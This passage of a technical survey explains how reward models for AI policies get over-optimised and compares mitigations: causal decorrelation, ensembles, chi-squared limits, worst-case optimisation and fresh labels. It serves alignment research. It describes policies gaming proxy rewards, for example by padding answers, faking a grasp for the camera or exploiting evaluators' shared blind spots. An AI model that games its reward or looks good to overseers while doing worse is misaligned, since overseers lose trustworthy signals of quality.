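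In the second, nobody measures the feature, but several labellers each judge by a different subset of hidden variables. The variables they all use can be recovered if each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of the variables and certain other conditions hold. These shared variables are the right ones to base the reward on only if every labeller cares about everything that matters and no spurious feature influences them all. Like IRM, this approach can't correct a bias that every labeller shares.

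The first theorem defines the good variables as those independent of the measured feature. In the skilled writers example, correctness isn't independent of length, so a method that followed this definition perfectly would discard correctness.

Ng and colleagues turned the first theorem into a method called CARD. It trains an autoencoder to reconstruct texts from two sets of hidden variables, keeps one set independent of the measured feature, and fits the reward model to that set alone. On product reviews whose topic misleadingly predicted their sentiment, worst-case accuracy rose from 31% to 60%. But a reward model that used both sets reached 55%, so most of the gain came from re-encoding the text, and leaving out the other set added only 5 points.

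### Results under shift and after optimisation

The table compares each method with an ordinary reward model. The tests differ too much to rank the methods against one another.

| Method | Training data | Other baselines | Accuracy under shift (ordinary model) | Optimised policy (ordinary model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads, Chen and colleagues | 22,065 comparisons of assistant answers | Length penalty, reward clipping, DPO | 45.4% (39.3%) when the longer answer is worse | Higher GPT-4 and human ratings at equal length |
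| Conditional MMD penalty, Wang and colleagues | 1,727 questions with a planted phrase | Unconditional penalty | 54% (47%) in the worst case, as re-run by Ng and colleagues on similar data | Phrase in every sample for 20% (93%) of prompts |
| PRISM, Ye and colleagues | 796,000 comparisons from eight datasets | RRM, two heads, other open reward models | 87.8% (84.7%) on RewardBench | Higher win rates with best-of-8 and DPO |
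| InfoRM, as re-run by Yang and colleagues | Maths solutions | GoalRM, which learns goal-based representations | 82.5% (83.0%) on five other maths sets | 49.9% (83.1%) of answers correct |
| CausalRM, Yang and colleagues | Maths solutions | GoalRM, InfoRM | 85.6% (83.0%) on the same sets | 89.6% (83.1%) of answers correct |
| CARD, Ng and colleagues | Questions with a planted phrase | MMD penalty, random scores | 63% (47%) in the worst case | Tests of reward models only |

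GoalRM's policy got 88.5% of the maths answers right, so CausalRM's lead over the best baseline was only about one point. PRISM's policy results are also a weak test of over-optimisation, because best-of-8 moves the policy only 1.2 nats from its starting point.

### When the unwanted feature is part of quality

Suppose an answer's true reward is A + D, where A is accuracy and D is useful detail, and its length is D + P, where P is padding. All three are independent with variance 1. The true reward then has a correlation of 0.5 with length, so a strict decorrelation penalty rules it out. The best linear reward that passes is

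$$A+\tfrac12D-\tfrac12P.$$

The proxy reward discourages padding, but it also gives detail only half the weight it has in the true reward. A policy would increase its proxy reward by trading 1.5 units of detail for one unit of accuracy, even though this lowers the true reward by half a point.

These drawbacks appear in experiments. When Wang and colleagues trained policies to classify film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced bias, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the biased topic fell from 74% to 58%. Ye and colleagues include GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness among PRISM's shortcut features, so the decorrelation term penalises the reward model for tracking helpfulness.

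One reply is to use the unconditional form of the penalty instead, which raised accuracy on the same film reviews to 88%. On Yelp reviews of shops and restaurants, however, both forms raised accuracy from 70% to about 98%, and on Amazon shoe reviews only the conditional form helped. Developers may be unable to tell from the data alone which form is right, but they can try both if they can measure the true reward.

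Another reply is to keep the penalty weak, so that it removes a feature only where the comparison data provide little support for keeping it. PRISM's weights never exceed 0.1, and its accuracy on RewardBench rose despite the questionable choice of features. Chen and colleagues' two-head model lost less than a point of accuracy. Modest penalties can evidently do little harm to accuracy on ordinary answers, but they also leave some of the bias for a policy to exploit.

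Removing a correlation can even create a new exploit. Suppose labellers dislike hedging, and long answers tend to hedge more. Let the true reward be A − H, where hedging H equals length L plus independent noise of the same variance. This reward correlates negatively with length, so the penalty rules it out too. The best linear reward that passes is A − H + L, which offsets the hedging in long answers with a bonus for length. In the training data, its scores are independent of length, and with normally distributed variables it also passes the unconditional MMD test. But once a policy learns to write long answers without hedging, every extra unit of length adds one point to the proxy reward and nothing to the true reward.

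## Cautious rewards, limits on policy change and fresh labels

A reward model will still overrate some answers, however carefully developers remove its known biases. Developers can try to limit the damage by giving low scores to answers the reward model may have misjudged, restricting how far training moves the policy, or continuing to collect labels as the policy changes.

### Ensembles and cautious scores

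If several reward models learned from the same comparisons but disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong about it. A developer can therefore train a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean of the scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty on the variance:

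$$\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2.$$

The table applies these rules to four invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree and are right | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
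| One model underrates it | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| All five overrate it | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The answer that one model overrates scores higher than the ordinary one under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules. However, the cautious rules also reject a good answer because one model underrates it, and no rule detects an error that all five models share.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed only in the random starting weights of their output layer and the order in which they saw the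 data.

With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats), ensembles gave final gold scores about 30% higher than a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold score never fell under the two cautious rules, but it did fall when the ensemble's mean was the reward and the labels were noisy.

Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented any fall in the gold score over 3,000 training steps. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same and ended with a much lower gold score, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty behaves like early stopping. However, all these runs stopped at a preset point, so the ensembles may only have delayed the fall until after that point.

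### Why similar reward models share errors

Suppose each reward model's error is s + eᵢ, where s is the same for all models and eᵢ is specific to model i. Averaging k models reduces the variance of the error from Var(s) + Var(e) to Var(s) + Var(e)/k. If both variances are 1, averaging five models reduces the total from 2 to 1.2, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 1. The models' disagreement depends only on the eᵢ, so it gives no information about s.

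In the four-answer example, a reward model could fit the labels with either quality or length. If even one member of an ensemble learned quality, the minimum of the members' scores would be low for D. If each member has a 20% chance of learning quality, the chance that at least one of five does is 67% when they learn independently, but only 20% when they all learn the same feature.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members come from language models pretrained separately with different random seeds, which is some evidence that shared errors between members matter in practice. Coste and colleagues started all their members from the same pretrained model, which takes much less compute but makes shared errors more likely.

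Even fine-tuning several copies takes memory and computing time. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* proposes one shared network with a separate linear output layer for each ensemble member, and uses the lowest of the members' scores. The members share nearly all their computation, so they probably share more errors too. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) instead seeks a measure of uncertainty that a developer can add to a single trained reward model.

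### What a cautious score guarantees

Suppose a developer knows a margin m(y) for each answer, so that the reward model's score r̂(y) is always within m(y) of the true reward r(y). If ŷ is the answer with the highest cautious score, r̂ − m, then for any other available answer y,

$$r(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat y)-m(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(y)-m(y)\;\ge\;r(y)-2\,m(y).$$

The chosen answer is therefore at most 2m(y) worse than y. Choosing the highest raw score gives a weaker guarantee: the chosen answer's reward is at least r(y) − m(y) − m(ŷ), where m(ŷ) is that answer's own margin. Hard optimisation tends to find answers with large margins.

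For example, suppose an ordinary answer scores 3 with a margin of 0.5, and a strange one scores 6 with a margin of 5. The strange answer's true reward could be anywhere from 1 to 11. Subtracting the margins gives cautious scores of 2.5 for the ordinary answer and 1 for the strange one, so a cautious developer chooses the ordinary answer and gets a true reward of at least 2.5.

The margins have to hold for every candidate. If they fail for one answer in a thousand, best-of-10,000 sampling will have about ten answers with wrong cautious scores to choose from. An ensemble's variance doesn't provide such a margin, because all its members can be wrong together.

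Also, if the developer's beliefs are correct, subtracting a margin from the posterior mean for caution can only lower the expected true reward. The developer subtracts one anyway because those beliefs may be wrong.

### A guarantee from correlation

A developer who can't tell which answers the proxy overrates can instead limit how far the policy moves. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives a guarantee based on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, measured on the reference policy's behaviour. The proxy can still be badly wrong about outcomes that policy rarely produces.

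Let z be the true reward minus its average under the reference policy, divided by its standard deviation there. Let z̃ be the proxy reward on the same scale, and r the correlation between the two. The ratio w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) compares the new policy with the reference policy, and the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. Since z and z̃ both average zero under the reference policy,

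$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde z-rz]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[(w-1)(\tilde z-rz)\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(w-1)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(\tilde z-rz)^2]}=\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The middle step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The last follows because z and z̃ have variance 1 and correlation r, so z̃ − rz has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z]\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde z]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

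With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation at χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations. A larger proxy gain of 1.2 at χ² = 4 guarantees only that the true reward doesn't fall. The result also holds for heavy-tailed errors as long as their variance is finite, whereas a KL limit can fail with such errors.

In the four-answer example, D is so rare under the reference policy that length and quality have a correlation of 0.94. The table shows the guarantee applied to the KL-penalised policies from the first section, with gains in standard deviations.

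| β | KL divergence (nats) | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2.54 | 199 | 4.06 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 0.5 | 6.88 | 994 | 8.25 | −2.47 | −2.43 |

The guarantee becomes negative when D dominates. As β falls from 2 to 1, the KL divergence rises 17-fold and the χ² divergence about 200-fold, so a χ² penalty discourages this change much more strongly than a KL penalty.

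A developer can maximise the guarantee by maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. With this penalty, π/π_ref grows linearly with an answer's score above a cut-off and is zero below it, whereas a KL penalty lets the ratio grow exponentially. In the example, the resulting policy produces C 96% of the time and D 4% of the time, with a mean quality of 3.87. No choice of β raises the KL-penalised policy's mean quality above about 3.25.

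That success depends on knowing r. A sample of 300 labelled answers from the reference policy has a 74% chance of missing D. Length and quality would then appear perfectly correlated, so λ would be zero and the optimal policy would produce only D.

Laidlaw and colleagues also define reward hacking as doing worse than the reference policy. A policy can therefore meet their guarantee after its true reward has passed its peak, as long as that reward stays above the reference policy's. They also prove that in some environments another policy beats the reference policy on both proxy and true reward, but no policy has a positive guarantee.

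### Tests of the chi-squared penalty

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can lead it to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the new policy's divergence from the reference policy in the states and actions it visits, instead of in its choice of action in each state. As in AIRL, they estimate this divergence with a discriminator, which here learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

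Tests of the method covered five settings. In traffic control, the proxy rewarded average speed, so cars learned to block a motorway's slip roads to keep the main road clear. The pandemic proxy omitted political downsides, and the diabetes proxy measured the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler to make every tomato plant look watered. The language-model test used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

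The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
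| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

In the diabetes test, penalising the states visited mattered more than using chi-squared, since a KL penalty on the same states and actions reached −48.9. This distinction did not apply to the language model, because a single answer has no later states to visit. In that test, chi-squared beat the KL penalty by only 0.13, which is less than the 0.27 by which the KL penalty's results varied between runs.

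The researchers reported results for the weight that gave the highest true reward, so the results show what the penalties can achieve when the best weight is already known. Even then, the chi-squared penalty achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward gave in the pandemic test, compared with more than four-fifths in the traffic and diabetes tests.

### Optimising against the worst possible reward

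The Cauchy-Schwarz guarantee isn't the strongest possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and find the one that is worst for a given policy. With both rewards on the standardised scale, the policy's true gain under that reward is

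$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde z]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde z]^2}.$$

For a proxy gain of 1 with χ² = 1 and r = 0.8, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. For the gain of 1.2 with χ² = 4, both formulas give 0. Both always change sign where the proxy gain equals √((1 − r²)χ²), so using either one leads to approving the same policies, and only the size of the promised gain differs.

The worst-case method trains the policy to maximise this formula. It protects against different possible true rewards, unlike robust optimisation over training environments. A second version rules out many implausible rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights.

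The table compares the resulting policies by true reward. The chi-squared penalty here is the original method from *Correlated Proxies*.

| Setting | Reference policy | Chi-squared penalty | Worst-case method | Worst-case method with known features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | Not run |
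| Grid world | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | Not run |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | Not run |

The worst-case method did not consistently achieve higher true reward, but it did better in the worst case it was designed for. In the traffic test, under the worst reward compatible with the assumed correlation, its policy scored −268 and the chi-squared penalty's policy scored −19,600. But the reference policy scores exactly 0 on this scale, so leaving it unchanged would have beaten both. Training the worst-case method evidently didn't find the policy that maximises its own objective.

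With known features, the worst case was positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. This assumes that the true reward uses only the features in the proxy. When Liu, Sun and Zheng recalculated the worst case with the true reward's features, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. So the guarantee failed when the proxy left out something that mattered, such as political costs.

The method is also sensitive to the assumed correlation, r. In the grid world, the reference policy earned a true reward of 5.96. The method earned 8.24 with r = 0.4, but only 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.37 with r = 0.9. In the traffic test, it beat the reference policy with r = 0.3 and r = 0.4, but did worse than that policy with every other tested value from 0.1 to 0.8. A low r should keep the policy close to the reference policy, so the very low reward at r = 0.1 suggests that training failed, not that the method was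 too cautious.

The original penalty had a similar problem. When Liu, Sun and Zheng used the theorem's formula to set its weight from r, the trained policies' true reward in the grid world was between 0.11 and 0.84 at every r they tried. One possible reason is that the discriminator underestimates how far the policy has moved. They found that the original discriminator was undertrained, and that policies trained with it visited states the reference policy never reached, where neither guarantee applies.

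They also tested an ensemble of five small reward models on the language-model task. The policy trained with it reached a true reward of 16.12, only 0.15 above the reference policy, and they conclude that ensembles alone aren't enough. But this ensemble used the mean of the models' rewards, a rule that had also failed for Coste and colleagues when labels were noisy, so we can infer little about the cautious rules from this result.

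### Moving the reference policy

Any fixed limit keeps the policy near a reference policy that may not be very good. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, try to loosen the limit without losing its protection. They train image generators and apply the KL penalty only to images whose proxy scores look suspicious.

Their measure of uncertainty compares rankings. Suppose an image beats 95% of its batch according to the proxy, but only 30% and 40% according to two other reward models. Its uncertainty is the proxy's 0.95 minus the other models' average of 0.35, or 0.60. They report that penalising the most uncertain images, roughly 10% of the total, was enough to prevent reward hacking. Focusing on large disagreements fits Bukharin and colleagues' results, but the method misses errors that all three models share.

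He and colleagues also replace the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the trained one. This lets the policy keep improving, but it can undo an ordinary KL limit. If R is the proxy reward, one round of training to the optimum gives π₁ ∝ π_ref·e^(R/β). A second round that starts from π₁ gives

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\,e^{R/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2R/\beta},$$

the same policy as a single round with half the penalty. In the four-answer example, two rounds at β = 2 raise D from 0.1% to 3.0% and then to 44.6%. The KL divergence within each round can look modest while the total keeps growing.

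### Reweighting old labels

A developer who lets the policy keep changing can also update the proxy. This can be done without new labels by reusing the old comparisons and giving more weight to those whose answers the new policy is more likely to produce than the reference policy. For a comparison of answers y and y′ drawn from the reference policy, the correct weight is w(y)·w(y′), where w is again π/π_ref. The weighted average loss then equals, in expectation, the loss on comparisons drawn from the new policy.

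Weighting the comparisons can help a reward model that is too simple to fit them all, because it makes the model more accurate on the answers that now matter. But a few comparisons soon carry most of the weight. By the usual rule of thumb, N weighted comparisons are about as informative as N/(1 + χ²)² unweighted ones. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² equals n²/(2n − 1), which gives the figures below.

| New policy | KL divergence (nats) | Value of 10,000 old comparisons |
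|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 5,625 |
| Best of 10 | 1.40 | 361 |
| Best of 100 | 3.62 | 4 |

Reweighting therefore works only for small changes in the policy. It also can't supply missing data, so it doesn't help if no old comparison includes D.

### Labels on the current policy's outputs

Fresh labels supply the missing comparisons. In the four-answer example, about 2 in 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy would compare D with another answer, while about 58 in 1,000 would at β = 2. At that point D makes up only 3% of the outputs and does little damage, so a developer could correct the reward model before training harder.

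In iterated training, the developer repeats this cycle: train the policy for a while, label some of its new outputs, refit the reward model and continue. How much each round changes the policy determines how far an exploit can spread before anyone sees it. Picking the best of ten answers, for example, can multiply the probability of any answer by at most ten. Suppose a developer trains the policy to imitate its own best-of-10 choices and labels 300 new outputs after each round. An exploit that starts at one output in 10,000 can then spread at most this fast:

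| Round | Largest possible share of outputs | Chance that 300 outputs include it at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 2 | 1% | 95% |
| 3 | 10% | Almost 100% |

People would probably see the exploit before it became common, although a few examples might not be enough to correct the reward model. By contrast, best-of-1,000 sampling could increase the exploit's frequency from one in 10,000 outputs to nearly one in ten in a single round. Limits on policy change and fresh labels therefore work well together.

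Updating the proxy has had mixed results. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, new labels clearly helped on only some tasks. Bukharin and colleagues delayed over-optimisation with rounds of adversarial training, though a second reward model identified the bad answers instead of people. In Baldo and colleagues' work, the policy exploited even a retrained reward model, which suggests that one update isn't enough if the policy then keeps training against a fixed proxy.

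### When labellers misjudge the new outputs

Fresh labels correct the reward model only if labellers judge the new outputs well. Random mistakes are not a serious problem because they average out over many labels, but more labels only make the reward model more confident in systematic mistakes.

Suppose labellers compare D with an equally common answer C, and wrongly prefer D 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model scores D higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. With β = 0.1, the next round of training makes D about 58 times as common as C. If labellers preferred D only 40% of the time, training would make D about 58 times rarer than C. Labellers can therefore be wrong quite often, but they must be right more than half the time about the outputs the policy is learning to produce.

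Optimisation makes this harder because it favours outputs that look good to labellers. The robotic hand that only seemed to grasp the ball would have passed every new round of labelling from the same camera angle, though better views of the ball would have helped.

AI labellers make each round cheaper, but they can introduce new errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in their survey that a reward based on another model's judgements inherits that model's blind spots, which the policy can learn to exploit. They also warn that repeated updates can leave the policy and its evaluator with the same blind spots. A developer who tracked only how often the two agreed might then think the policy was improving.

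### What each response costs

Ensembles need no extra labels, but training and running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as one, unless the models share a network. The extra computation matters most when the ensemble scores many answers. Coste and colleagues' largest best-of-n test generated and scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

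Chi-squared limits need only one reward model, but in tasks with many steps they also need a good discriminator. Training the discriminator thoroughly raised total training time from about 7 hours to 37 in Liu, Sun and Zheng's diabetes test, and from 5 hours to 10 in the traffic test.

Limits on policy change also rule out good outcomes that the reference policy almost never produces. If the reference policy writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts, a policy that writes it half the time has a χ² of about 250,000. Even with a correlation of 0.94, the proxy reward would have to rise by 168 standard deviations for the guarantee to cover this change. Cautious scoring can rule out the same answer, since different reward models are likely to give something so unusual different scores.

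With fresh labels, people can approve the excellent answer once it appears, and later rounds can make it common. But every round takes human time. Ten rounds of 300 outputs take only 3,000 judgements, but finding exploits that are a tenth as common takes ten times as many. Each judgement may also take longer as the outputs become more complex.

A developer who never updates the proxy has to limit optimisation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that if a fixed proxy scores only outcomes, avoiding catastrophe in complex environments requires limiting the agent's capabilities.
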